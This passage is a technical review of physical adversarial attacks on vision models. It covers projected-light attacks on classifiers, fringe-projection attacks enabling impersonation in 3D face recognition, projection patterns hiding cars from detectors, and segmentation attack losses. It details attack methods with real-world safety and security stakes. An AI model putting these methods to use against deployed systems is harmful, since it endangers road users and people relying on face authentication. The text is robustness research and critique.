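Gnanasambandam and colleagues also asked when an attack is impossible. They studied a linear classifier with two classes, which multiplies each value in the photograph by a weight θ, adds up the results, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. If the object's total is positive, an attack must bring it below zero using a change that lies within both Ω and the size limit α. M stretches the cube of possible projector values and V then skews it, so the colours the projector can produce at each pixel fill a slanted box. If this box is thin, the attacker may not have enough room to reach the other class.

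For a linear classifier, this limit can be worked out as a sum. Suppose the weights at the made-up pixel are 2 for red and −1 for green. One unit of red light changes the total by 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, and one unit of green light changes it by 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1. The attacker does best by switching red off, which lowers the total by 0.242, and turning green to full power, which lowers it by another 0.078. The projector can therefore lower the total by 0.32 at this pixel. Someone who edited the image file could set red to 0 and green to 1, and lower it by 1.52. If the largest possible reductions across all pixels add up to less than the original total, no projection pattern can change the label. (The published derivation contains a sign error that would push the total away from the target class, but the shape of the limit stays the same.)

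Gnanasambandam and colleagues call this a theoretical guarantee and go too far in claiming that it identifies exactly which objects an attacker can fool. The networks they attacked are not linear, so a calculation based on one set of weights cannot prove that no pattern would fool them. A failed attack does not prove it either, because PGD may miss a pattern that works. The calculation also relies on T being exact, although the equations leave out blur and light that bounces between surfaces.

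The analysis is more useful for predicting how hard a material is to attack. Gnanasambandam and colleagues expect fabric and rough surfaces to be easy targets, because V is invertible there and the box is large. They expect shiny or saturated surfaces to be difficult. An apple reflects the projector's light like a mirror, and a bright red shirt is already so red that more light hardly changes its colour.

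### OPAD on real objects

In their main experiment, Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested some of these predictions on a cardigan, a teddy bear, a basketball and a mug. For each object, they tried to produce four wrong labels from two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, under two limits on the change. Each cell in the table counts successes out of four for one combination of object, classifier and limit.

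| Target label | Cardigan | Teddy bear | Basketball | Mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poncho | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wool | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Buckler (a small shield) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Whiskey jug | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total out of 16 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Overall, 31 of the 64 attacks (48%) succeeded. VGG-16 gave the wrong label in 17 of its 32 attacks and ResNet-50 in 14 of its 32. Results differed much more between objects than between the two models. Gnanasambandam and colleagues concluded that the attacks that failed did so because of the optics, not the optimisation.

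The table only partly supports this. The mug's surface was the same in every attack, yet the light turned it into a whiskey jug three times out of four and never into a poncho. The result must therefore also depend on which classes the classifier already treats as similar. The teddy bear also fits poorly, because its fabric surface should have made it easy to attack. The researchers did not report the size of Ω for any of the four objects, so the prediction has not been tested directly.

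According to the university's announcement, the attack can give an object any desired label in a single shot. It is single-shot in the sense that the attacker computes the pattern after calibration and projects it once, without the repeated trials that Nichols and Jasper needed. The claim about labels is overstated, since 33 of the 64 attacks in the experiment failed.

A second experiment provides better evidence for the scene model itself. Gnanasambandam and colleagues attacked a real book with 15 target labels, once with their own calibration and once with the overall colour correction that Nguyen and colleagues had used on faces, keeping the rest of the attack the same. OPAD succeeded for ten labels, and the overall correction succeeded for three of those ten and no others. If the two calibrations were equally good, the chance that one of them would win all seven labels where the results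 differed would be about 1 in 64. The experiment used only one book, however.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues also tested the attack on the book at four strengths. A weak pattern was enough to make the classifier label the book a "comic book", but "pretzel" required a stronger one. Some failures in the main experiment may therefore be due to the strength chosen for it. The researchers state that the attack cannot be made unnoticeable, because the light has to overcome losses in the projector and the scene as well as the classifier's resistance.

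In the best-known result, a 3,600-lumen projector cast a pattern computed with PGD onto a metal stop sign outdoors, and a classifier trained on German traffic signs classified it as "Speed 30". In another test, the researchers made the classifier output "Speed limit 60", then moved the camera by 30 degrees and changed the zoom. The attack worked until the sign became very small in the image. They also computed a pattern for a camera sensitivity of ISO 800 and photographed the sign at settings from 200 to 3,200. The attack failed only at 3,200, where many pixels were saturated.

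OPAD's results show that the attack is possible, but they are individual photographs and do not provide a success rate. SLAP's stop-sign tests covered thousands of video frames. However, OPAD made the model classify a sign as a specific wrong one, while SLAP only stopped models from detecting the stop sign.

### How PCNet predicts the photograph

Huang and Ling replaced the equations with PCNet, the "project-and-capture network". It takes the projection pattern, a photograph of the scene under plain grey light from the projector, and a mask that marks where the projector's light arrives directly. It then predicts the photograph the camera would take with the pattern projected onto the scene.

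The first part, WarpingNet, computes which point of the pattern lights each camera pixel. It begins with an affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, stretch and slant the whole pattern. A thin-plate spline then bends the result smoothly, and a small network makes finer corrections. If a camera pixel maps to the point (97.4, 60.2) in the pattern, WarpingNet takes a weighted average of the four pattern pixels around that point, so gradients can flow back to those four pixels.

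WarpingNet does not account for shadows. If a bucket stood in front of a wall, WarpingNet would place part of the pattern on a strip of wall that the bucket blocks from the projector. Huang and Ling find such areas by projecting a checkerboard and then shifting it. Directly lit places switch between light and dark, while shadowed places receive only scattered light and barely change. Multiplying the warped pattern by a mask of the directly lit places sets it to zero in the shadows.

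PCNet then multiplies the masked pattern by the grey-lit photograph to make a rough estimate of the reflected light. For example, a pattern value of 0.8 on a surface with a recorded value of 0.5 gives 0.4. The second part, ShadingNet, is a convolutional network that refines this estimate. One branch takes the masked pattern, the other takes the photograph and the rough estimate, and the network merges the two branches into the predicted image.

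ShadingNet learns the projector's response and how colours mix from examples, not from built-in formulas. It predicts each pixel from a neighbourhood of input pixels, so it can also learn blur and some of the light that spills between nearby surfaces. OPAD's equations cannot represent either effect because they handle each pixel separately.

For each scene, Huang and Ling spent three minutes projecting 500 different patterns and photographing the results. They then trained the network to predict the photographs, matching both pixel values and structure, which took about six and a half minutes on three graphics cards.

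They tested PCNet on 200 further patterns per scene. One measure they used to compare the predicted and real photographs was ΔE, a colour difference designed to match human vision, where 0 means identical. It averaged 3.07, or 3.39 without the mask and the rough estimate. This error is large compared with the effect of the attacks, which changed the scene by an average ΔE of 2.70 to 4.65. But the test patterns were colourful and strongly textured, so the error may well be smaller for a faint attack pattern.

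Such errors can make an attack weaker than predicted. In one example, a classifier recognised a soccer ball under plain light with 99% probability. PCNet predicted that the attack would make the classifier label the ball a table lamp with 95% probability. The attack still worked in the real photograph, but the probability was only 63%.

### Alternating between error and visibility

An attacker who stops as soon as the simulated attack works is likely to fail in the real scene. Huang and Ling confirmed this with PerC-AL, a digital method that searches for changes only just strong enough to fool the model. Its patterns failed after projection until the researchers required the attack to reach a higher confidence.

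Their own algorithm starts from plain grey and runs for 50 steps. At each step PCNet predicts the photograph, and the algorithm checks the classifier's probability for the target label and the size of the change, d. It measures d as an L2 distance, which is based on squared colour differences. The rule for a targeted attack is:

- If the probability is below 0.9, or d is below a chosen threshold, change the pattern to raise the probability.
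- Otherwise, change the pattern to reduce d.

After every step, the algorithm clips the pattern to the projector's range. At the end it returns the successful pattern with the smallest d.

The algorithm starts making a pattern fainter only once the pattern has passed both thresholds, so the threshold on d works as a floor. With that threshold at 5, the algorithm still strengthens a pattern that has reached a probability of 0.93 with d at 4.5, even though the simulated attack has already succeeded. The extra strength helps the pattern survive errors in PCNet and noise in the camera. Huang and Ling also tried the simpler method of minimising a weighted sum of the two goals, but it performed worse.

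### Success and stealthiness in 13 scenes

Huang and Ling tested SPAA in 13 scenes with the projector and camera about 1.5 metres from the object. In each scene they attacked three classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet-18 and VGG-16), each with ten target labels and one untargeted attack. That makes 390 targeted and 39 untargeted attempts at each threshold.

The SPAA paper compared its method with two others. The first was Nichols and Jasper's one-pixel search, with the pixel enlarged to a 41 by 41 block because a single pixel had no effect at this resolution. The second had two steps: PerC-AL altered the photograph, then the network CompenNet++ generated a projection pattern meant to reproduce the altered version.

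The table gives averages over the three classifiers. Huang and Ling report the averages for SPAA, and those for the other two methods were calculated from their results for each classifier. SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Less visible attacks have a lower L2 and ΔE and a higher SSIM.

| Method | Targeted success | Untargeted success | L2 | ΔE | SSIM |
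|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA, threshold 5 | 61.3% | 94.9% | 6.40 | 2.70 | 0.937 |
| SPAA, threshold 7 | 81.0% | 100% | 7.84 | 3.31 | 0.903 |
| SPAA, threshold 9 | 87.2% | 100% | 9.65 | 4.00 | 0.870 |
| SPAA, threshold 11 | 89.7% | 100% | 11.52 | 4.65 | 0.841 |
| Two-step method | 31.5% | 94.9% | 7.56 | 2.76 | 0.946 |
| One-pixel search | 0% | 15.4% | 8.22 | 2.44 | 0.975 |

In targeted attacks at the lowest threshold, SPAA succeeded almost twice as often as the two-step method, with about the same ΔE. The two methods tied on untargeted attacks, and the two-step method had a slightly better SSIM. The two-step method's weakness was visible in a scene with a bucket. PerC-AL had placed part of the change in the bucket's shadow, where no projected light could reach, and the real projection left dark marks on the bucket. Zeng and colleagues had the same problem in simulated scenes when they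 tried to reproduce an altered image with lighting.

However, part of SPAA's advantage may come from its mask. CompenNet++ trained on the same 500 photographs but had neither the mask nor the rough estimate of reflected light. The experiment therefore tested the combined effect of searching through a scene model and handling shadows better. Huang and Ling measured how the mask improved PCNet's predictions, but not how much it raised the attack's success rate.

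These measures can be a poor guide to what people notice. The one-pixel search had the best ΔE and SSIM in the table, although it put an obvious coloured square on the scene. The square was small, so it had little effect on an average over the whole image.

An attacker who wants to limit visible colour differences does better by minimising them directly. When Huang and Ling's algorithm minimised the colour difference ΔE instead of L2, a threshold of 9 gave 86.2% targeted success with a ΔE of 3.25. The L2 version at a threshold of 7 had a similar ΔE, 3.31, but succeeded in only 81.0% of attempts.

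All the stealthiness figures compare the attack with the scene under plain grey light from the projector at about half its input level, not with the scene when the projector is off. A bystander who saw the projector switch on would notice a much larger change than the table shows.

### What ties both models to one scene and camera

Neither group tested the other's method, and their success rates are not comparable because the groups attacked different objects, used different target labels and allowed changes of different sizes. OPAD needs six photographs and a few simple fits, while SPAA needs 503 photographs, including the grey-lit scene and the two checkerboards, and a new training run for every scene. Even so, SPAA's whole process took only about ten minutes from the first photograph to the last attack.

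OPAD's equations also assume that the camera pixel corresponding to each projector pixel is already known, whereas WarpingNet learns this alignment from the photographs. In shadows, the camera barely responds to the projector, so the measured colour ratios in OPAD's equations are mostly noise. PCNet handles shadows explicitly, but an attacker cannot inspect its weights to see which surfaces will respond to light, as they can with V.

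A change in the room's lighting changes b in OPAD, but the attacker can in principle measure b again from one new photograph if the camera settings and surfaces stay the same. PCNet is trained on photographs taken under one lighting condition. Its grey-lit input photograph would show the new lighting, but its training included no examples of such a change. Huang and Ling list sensitivity to ambient light among SPAA's limitations.

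Both models become invalid if the camera moves. OPAD stores V and b for each camera pixel, so after a shift of a few pixels, the values measured on a red label may be applied to the white wall beside it. PCNet's warp, mask and grey-lit photograph also describe a single view. Moving an object causes the same mismatch, even if the camera stays fixed.

When only the camera moves, the projected light stays on the object, so a pattern can still work even though the model that produced it is no longer valid. The pattern on the stop sign still worked after a 30-degree change of view, helped by the sign being flat. On a scene with depth, the new view can hide parts of the pattern behind the object or move them out of the frame. *CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that SPAA's untargeted success averaged 64.68% over seven camera poses. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) traces the problem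 to PCNet, which ties each pattern to the view it was computed for.

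## 2022 to 2024: attacks on 3D scanners and on curved objects

In attacks on ordinary cameras, the shape of the scene matters because it bends and shadows the projected pattern. A structured-light scanner uses projected light to measure shape, so an attacker who changes the light can change the measured shape. In *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked face recognition this way. They first posted the work in 2022 and added success rates on real people in the 2023 version. In *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024) attacked ordinary cameras, extending SLAP's method from flat signs to the curved body of a car.

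### How a scanner turns fringes into depth

The scanner's projector and camera are a known distance apart. Each column of projector pixels emits a thin sheet of light, and each camera pixel receives light along one line. The software uses the fringes to identify which column lit the point recorded by a camera pixel, then calculates where the pixel's line meets that column's sheet, a step called triangulation.

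Lv and Kemao (2023), in *Modeling the measurement precision of Fringe Projection Profilometry*, describe the usual method, phase shifting. The projector shows N patterns of vertical stripes whose brightness follows a cosine wave, and moves the wave sideways by 1/N of its length each time. In the nth photograph, a camera pixel records:

Iₙ = A + B cos(φ + 2π(n − 1)/N)

A is the average brightness at that point, B is the strength of the fringes there, and φ is the phase, the point's position within the wave. The software recovers φ from the N photographs:

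φ = −arctan[Σ Iₙ sin(2π(n − 1)/N) / Σ Iₙ cos(2π(n − 1)/N)]

With four patterns this reduces to φ = arctan[(I₄ − I₂)/(I₁ − I₃)]. The phase repeats every fringe, so the scanner also needs the fringe's number, k. Li and colleagues' scanner gets it from extra patterns that number the fringes in a binary code. If each fringe is T columns wide, the projector column is T(φ + 2πk)/(2π).

Suppose a pixel records 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.50 in the four photographs. The phase is arctan(0/0.60), or zero. Now a little stray light raises the fourth value to 0.52. The phase becomes arctan(0.02/0.60), about 0.033 radians, and with fringes 40 columns wide the software picks a position 0.21 columns away from the true one. For the simplest arrangement of camera and projector, Lv and Kemao's model gives the resulting depth error as:

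δz ≈ (T/2π) · (z²/fb) · δφ

Here z is the distance to the object, f is the projector's focal length in pixels, and b is the distance between the projector and the camera. For a face 1.5 metres away, with f = 2,000 and b = 30 centimetres, one column corresponds to 3.75 millimetres of depth, so the point moves by about 0.8 millimetres. If the scanner used 12 patterns and the same disturbance of 0.02 affected only one photograph, the point would move at most about a third as far.

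Errors of this size also occur without an attacker. Zhang, Liu and Zhu (2025), in *Binomial Self-Compensation*, used ordinary four-step scanning on a flat plate moving at 88 millimetres per second. Because the plate moved between photographs, the scan contained ripples with an error of 0.32 millimetres. A face recogniser has to tolerate such errors, so an attacker needs either larger errors or small ones coordinated across many points.

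The subtractions in the four-pattern formula also limit what an attacker can do. If a second projector adds a steady 0.02 to all four photographs, I₄ − I₂ and I₁ − I₃ stay the same, so the point does not move. Darker skin scales every value by the same factor, which cancels in the division. A fixed pattern that changes how a stop sign looks to a camera would therefore hardly affect an ideal phase-shifting scanner, unless it saturated the sensor or added enough noise to hide the fringes.

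### Two ways to corrupt a face scan

Li and colleagues designed one attack for scanners that take several photographs and another for scanners that take only one. In both, the attacker has full access to the recognition model, which identifies a person from a cloud of 3D points.

In the phase-shifting attack, the attacker alters the scanner's own fringe patterns. Shifting the fringes that land on the tip of the nose makes the software match that point to the wrong column and calculate the wrong depth. In the example above, a shift of about 2.7 columns, or 24 degrees of phase, produces a false displacement of one centimetre.

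The attack needs a gradient from the recogniser's answer back to those fringes. The scanner's software blocks it, because it matches camera pixels to whole-numbered projector columns, and a whole number cannot change by a tiny amount. Li and colleagues therefore optimise the phase map, which varies continuously, and convert it to whole columns only at the end. With P for the point cloud and L for the recogniser's loss, the chain rule gives:

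dL/dφ = (dL/dP)(dP/dφ)

The algorithm computes dL/dP by backpropagation through the recogniser and dP/dφ from the triangulation formula. At each step it discards the sideways part of the gradient, so each point moves only towards or away from the camera and stays at the same camera pixel. A penalty on the total phase change tends to keep the number of altered points small. The penalty is heavier near the centre of the face, where people notice distortions more easily.

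The algorithm also keeps each phase within one fringe of its starting value, because the software might otherwise assign the point to the wrong fringe. This still allows large shifts. In the made-up scanner, a change of one fringe would move a point about 14 centimetres closer or about 17 centimetres farther away. Light can therefore make points appear in mid-air, which a 3D-printed mask can't do because its points have to lie on a solid surface.

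Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker rarely controls the scanner's own projector, so their phase superposition attack uses a second one. It targets a scanner that takes a single fringe photograph and estimates the phase from it with a pair of neural networks. With only one photograph, the software cannot subtract steady light. *Single Fringe Phase Retrieval for Translucent Object Measurements* describes a similar trade-off in older single-photograph methods. They are prone to errors at sharp edges, while methods that use several photographs have more information about the phase.

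To compute the extra light, the attacker must predict how a face reflects it. Li and colleagues use the Lambertian model, which describes a perfectly matt surface:

I = a · n · (s₁ + s₂)

The reflectance a is the share of light the skin returns, n is the direction the surface faces, and s₁ and s₂ are the light from the scanner's projector and the attacker's projector. Another network, SfSNet, estimates a and n from one photograph of the face. If a patch of skin reflects 60% of the light and is tilted 60° away from the attacker's projector, an extra 0.10 of light raises the patch's brightness in the photograph by 0.6 × cos 60° × 0.10 = 0.03. The team also fitted a curve to the projector's nonlinear response. Gradients then pass back from the recogniser through the point cloud, the phase networks and the reflection model to the extra light.

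Li and colleagues point out that skin is translucent and harder to model than a stop sign. The Lambertian model leaves out light that enters the skin and emerges somewhere else. They judge the model's simulated faces to be photorealistic but do not report how far its predicted fringe images differ from real ones.

### Head movement

Both attacks must work even when the person moves. Li and colleagues extend expectation over transformation to three dimensions. At each step, they randomly rotate and shift the reconstructed point cloud. They also select a new sample of points and rescale it, as the recognition system does, and optimise the average result.

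This simulates a head whose false points turn with it. But the projected fringes stay in place, so when a head moves sideways, the same distortion falls on a different patch of skin. The random transformations also leave out movement between fringe photographs, which caused the ripples that Zhang and colleagues measured.

In simulation, the transformations still raised targeted success by 20 to 34 percentage points, depending on the recogniser, when combined with the restriction to depth changes and the rescaling step. They also made the attack slightly larger.

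### Results on simulated and real faces

For the digital tests, Li and colleagues trained five recognisers on three public collections of face scans, the largest with over 400 people, and on their own scans of ten people. The table shows the phase-shifting attack's success rates. The targets were people chosen at random. The last column gives the best targeted result from four older attacks, which compute changes to the point cloud without modelling the scanner.

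| Recogniser | Untargeted | Targeted | Best older attack, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 95% | 62% | 58% |
| PointNet++ (single-scale) | 93% | 37% | 45% |
| PointNet++ (multi-scale) | 99% | 26% | 38% |
| DGCNN | 96% | 55% | 43% |
| CurveNet | 97% | 57% | 53% |

Li and colleagues write that their targeted attack outperforms all the older ones except KNNadv, but in their own results, three of the four older attacks beat it on both versions of PointNet++. Its clearer advantage is that it changes the face less. Averaged over the five recognisers, it added about a quarter less error than the attack with the next smallest error.

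An untargeted attack computed for one recogniser also fooled another in 32% of cases on average, compared with 18% for C&W, an older attack. In this test, both methods always fooled the recogniser they were computed for, so full access to the target model still made a large difference.

The physical tests used an industrial camera and home projectors about 1.5 metres from ten people. Li and colleagues report the same success rates for both attacks, 90% untargeted and 40% targeted. If each person counted once, that means nine and four successes out of ten. Four successes would be compatible with a true targeted rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the trial shows that impersonation is possible but provides little evidence of how often it works.

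Another weakness of the untargeted result is that any large scanning error might stop the system from recognising someone. The main paper reports no control with random fringe shifts or unoptimised light to rule this out. The targeted result is harder to explain as an accident, since the recogniser could have returned any of hundreds of names.

Li and colleagues mention Apple's Face ID as an example of structured-light recognition, but they tested a scanner they built themselves. They expect the method to extend to infrared scanners but did not test it on one.

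### Colour and shape on a model car

Zhou and colleagues wanted to hide a car from the object detectors YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN. They assumed full access to the detector but no knowledge of the victim's camera. They modelled colour with the same kind of small network as SLAP, and trained it on photographs of the car under a series of projected colours.

SLAP could line up its pattern with a flat sign by correcting the perspective. On the back of a car, straight lines in the pattern bend, and they bend differently from each viewpoint. Zhou and colleagues model this with a thin-plate spline, as in SPAA's WarpingNet. Instead of training a network to find the warp, they projected a checkerboard and marked its corners by hand, both in the original pattern and in the photograph of the car. The spline is:

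g(x, y) = f(x, y) + Σ wᵢ rᵢ² log rᵢ

The function f is an affine transformation of the whole pattern, and rᵢ is the distance from the point (x, y) to the ith marked corner. The weights wᵢ are chosen so that every marked corner lands where it appears in the photograph. The mapping is smooth between the corners, so it would poorly model a sharp crease or a gap in the bodywork there.

The spline maps one flat image to another and contains no depth information, although the attack is called a "3D projection attack". Each viewing angle therefore needs its own photograph and warp. *VIPA*, from 2026, instead simulates the projector and camera in a way that holds across viewpoints.

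Using both models, Zhou and colleagues optimise the pattern with SLAP's formula, but they also average over photographs of the car from several angles, each with its own warp. The detection loss is again a sum over all the boxes the detector proposes, here of its confidence that each box contains a car. Lowering the confidence of only the top box would not be enough, because the detector could still find the car in another box.

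The pattern is also a coarse grid of single-colour cells, like SLAP's, so that it looks much the same from different distances. (The polarised-light attack on glass segmentation also uses a coarse grid.)

### Results by detector and light level

All the physical results come from tests on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car in a lecture room, with a 3,000-lumen projector. A phone on a sliding rail filmed the car from up to 20 degrees on either side. The table gives the average share of frames at 1.5 metres in which the detector did not report any car with a confidence above 0.6.

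| Room light | YOLOv3, projector off | YOLOv3, attack | Mask R-CNN, projector off | Mask R-CNN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 0% | 59% | 26% | 46% |
| 200 lux | 0% | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| 500 lux | 0% | 23% | 25% | 18% |

The effect on YOLOv3 is clear at every light level. Mask R-CNN missed the model car in at least a quarter of frames even without the attack. The projection raised its miss rate by 20 percentage points at 100 lux and by only six at 200 lux. At 500 lux, Mask R-CNN missed the car less often with the attack than without it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that Mask R-CNN is more resilient, which fits these figures, but its frequent failure to recognise the toy as a car makes the attack's effect harder to judge. As in SLAP, they counted only Mask R-CNN's labelled boxes and did not examine its pixel masks.

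The paper's headline success rate of up to 100% applies to YOLOv3 at 100 lux, at distances of 1.5 to 2 metres and no more than 7.5 degrees off centre. Zhou and colleagues also report an average of about 96% for these distances and angles, but do not say at which light levels. These angles make up three-eighths of the filmed range, so if the frames were spread evenly, a 96% success rate there would make the overall average at least 36%. The table shows lower averages at both 200 and 500 lux, so the 96% figure is very unlikely to include those light levels.

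SLAP made YOLOv3 miss a stop sign in every frame at 120 lux, over a wider range of angles. A curved target may be harder to attack, but the two experiments also differed in the object, the projector and the area the pattern covered. Zhou and colleagues show that the simulated and photographed patterns look alike, but they do not measure the difference or test a pattern computed without the warp. Their results therefore do not show how much the geometric model contributed.

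They treat 1.5 to 2.5 metres from the model car as equivalent to 15 to 25 metres from a real car. This works for the car's size in the image but not for the projected light. A full-sized car has 100 times the surface area, so lighting the same share of it equally brightly would take 300,000 lumens. The brightness of room light or daylight doesn't change with the size of the car.

Zhou and colleagues also describe projecting onto a traffic cone, to make a self-driving car enter a construction site, and onto a moving car from another vehicle. They report no results for either scenario. They expect the attack to work only on targets that are still or moving slowly relative to the projector, and suggest that parked cars and cones are the most suitable targets.

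### False depth and false appearance

The two attacks use geometry for different purposes. The scanner uses geometry to calculate shape from light, and the attacker exploits that calculation to produce a false shape. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a person's identity from cameras, also classes this as an attack that corrupts the acquisition of 3D data. In the car attack, the attacker takes the car's shape as fixed and uses the warp only to put each colour in the right place. The detector receives an ordinary photograph and does not measure depth.

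An attacker targeting a phase-shifting scanner must therefore make the altered fringes appear in the correct photographs of the sequence, but surface colour and steady room light largely cancel out. On the car, one still pattern is enough, but the paintwork and room light interfere with it, and the table shows how quickly they make it fail.

Networks that estimate depth from a single ordinary photograph infer it from appearance, so a still pattern can change their estimate without interfering with a scanner. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) describes such an attack, which made parts of real objects disappear from the estimated depth. The attack did not use the network's weights. Like Nichols and Jasper's search, it optimised the pattern with the projector and camera running, so the photographs already included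 the effects of distortion, room light and noise.

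## Gradient attacks on segmentation networks, 2017 to 2026

An attack on a classifier has to change one label per image. A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel, and Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, put the number of labels an attacker has to change at 100,000 or more. Changing one label can also interfere with changing another, because each depends on a wide area of the image and these areas overlap. Brightening one spot may push one pixel towards a wrong label and its neighbour back towards the right one.

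### The first attacks on label maps

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) described how a change to the image that moves one pixel toward its target label can move another pixel away from its own. They attacked FCN-8s, an early segmentation network, and chose the full label map it should produce. One target was the network's own output from an earlier moment, so that footage from a fixed surveillance camera would still be labelled as an empty shop during a burglary. The other was the current label map with all pedestrians removed, where each pedestrian pixel took the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel.

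Their noise was universal, so one pattern worked on images the attacker had never seen. They averaged the gradient over a set of training images and built the pattern by repeating a small tile, which kept it from fitting those images too closely. They report that barely perceptible noise produced nearly the same segmentation map for arbitrary street scenes. A physical attacker also needs a pattern that works on unseen images, because it has to be ready before the camera takes the picture. But digital noise adds the same value to a pixel whatever the scene contains, while the effect of projected light depends on the surface it hits.

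*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) compared segmentation networks under FGSM and its multi-step variants. According to the summary in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024), networks with residual connections, which let information skip over layers, resisted the attacks better than older networks with much larger capacity. Processing the image at several scales also helped. These results suggested that segmentation networks had some built-in protection, but the attacks used a loss poorly suited to segmentation.

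### Why a plain sum of losses stalls

The usual loss is cross-entropy. At a single pixel it equals −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. An ordinary PGD attack on segmentation raises this loss averaged over all pixels.

The loss keeps growing as p, the predicted probability of the true class, approaches zero, even after the pixel's predicted label has changed. Its gradient with respect to the network's score for the true class has size 1 − p. The next step therefore depends most on pixels the network already gets completely wrong, and hardly at all on those it still classifies correctly with high confidence.

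Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into two parts and changed their weights as the attack proceeded:

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ Lⱼ + λ/N · Σ Lₖ, with λ = (t − 1)/2T

The first sum covers the pixels that are still correctly classified, and the second covers those already misclassified. N is the number of pixels, t is the current step and T is the number of steps. At the first step λ is zero, so only the correctly classified pixels count. By the last step λ is almost one half, and the two groups have nearly equal weight. Gu and colleagues found that ignoring the misclassified pixels throughout worked less well, because some of them returned to the correct label.

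Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced this two-way split with a weight for each pixel:

L = Σ cos(pᵢ, yᵢ) · Lᵢ

Here pᵢ lists the network's probabilities for all classes at pixel i, and yᵢ has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The cosine is near 1 when the network is confident and correct, and falls smoothly towards 0 as the true class loses probability. SegPGD's weight jumps when a pixel's predicted label changes and depends on the step number, while CosPGD's depends only on the current prediction.

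The table shows a made-up four-pixel image with two classes. The last four columns give each pixel's influence, which is (1 − p) times the attack's weight. For CosPGD, the calculation treats the cosine as fixed during the step.

| Pixel | p for true class | Plain sum | SegPGD, step 1 of 10 | SegPGD, step 6 of 10 | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
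| 2 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Share of wrong pixels | | 78% | 0% | 54% | 36% |

Suppose brightening one value in the image would raise the loss at pixels 1 and 2 and lower it by the same mechanism at pixels 3 and 4. PGD follows only the sign of the plain sum, in which the wrong pixels (3 and 4) outweigh the correct ones (1 and 2) by 1.75 to 0.50. PGD therefore darkens the value, which makes pixels 1 and 2 harder to change. CosPGD brightens it, and so does SegPGD at its first step.

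On unprotected networks, the better losses mainly save time. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, letting each pixel value change by at most 8/255. After 100 steps, the network's mean IoU had fallen from about 76% to 6.8% under PGD, 2.7% under SegPGD and almost zero under CosPGD, all low enough to make the segmentation map useless.

The ranking is less clear on a network trained to resist attacks. With an allowance of 12/255, Agnihotri and colleagues measured a mean IoU of 21.5 after ten steps of CosPGD and 22.2 after ten of SegPGD. After 300 steps, SegPGD was stronger, with a mean IoU of 11.3 against 12.7 for CosPGD. Croce and colleagues found a much larger advantage for SegPGD at the same allowance, 15.8 against 26.4. The way CosPGD turns the network's scores into probabilities may explain part of the disagreement, since Agnihotri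 and colleagues found one variant much weaker than their own.

### Robust training and how to measure it

In adversarial training, developers attack a network during training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. Whether this has worked depends heavily on the attack used to check it. For example, Agnihotri and colleagues found that the published test code for DDC-AT, an early adversarial training method for segmentation, assumed pixel values from 0 to 1. The images used 0 to 255, so the original robustness figures were wrong. The table shows later tests of DDC-AT's PSPNet model on Pascal VOC, all with an allowance of 8/255.

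| Attack | Tested by | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | | about 76 |
| CosPGD, 2 steps | Agnihotri and colleagues | 66.9 |
| CosPGD, 10 steps | Agnihotri and colleagues | 23.0 |
| PGD, 100 steps | Gu and colleagues | 10.5 |
| SegPGD, 300 steps | Croce and colleagues | 1.3 |
| SEA, three attacks of 300 steps | Croce and colleagues | 0.0 |

The segmentation ensemble attack (SEA) runs three attacks and keeps the most damaging results. The first uses the cross-entropy loss but ignores pixels that are already misclassified. The second also divides each pixel's loss by how common its class is. The third uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between the prediction and the true label. Its gradient fades to zero once a pixel is completely wrong.

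The second attack targets mean IoU, which is hard to optimise directly because it combines the results for every test image. Croce and colleagues use the fact that a class's IoU can never exceed the share of its true pixels that the network finds. In the earlier four-by-four grid, the network found three of the six glass pixels, a share of 0.5, but two false detections reduced the IoU to 0.375. Lowering that share for every class therefore forces mean IoU down. Dividing by class size keeps the attack from focusing mostly on large classes such as road or sky.

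Croce and colleagues then trained more robust networks by starting from image classifiers that had already undergone adversarial training. After 50 passes through the Pascal VOC training images, with two attack steps per image, a network trained this way had a mean IoU of 60.8 under an attack of 4/255, compared with 0.1 for a network with an ordinary start.

The next table gives mean IoU under SEA. UPerNet and Segmenter are segmentation networks, and ADE20K is a harder dataset with 150 classes. A dash means the comparison did not include that setting.

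| Network and dataset | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 77.2 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Robust UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 75.9 | – | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| Robust UPerNet, ADE20K | 31.7 | – | 17.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
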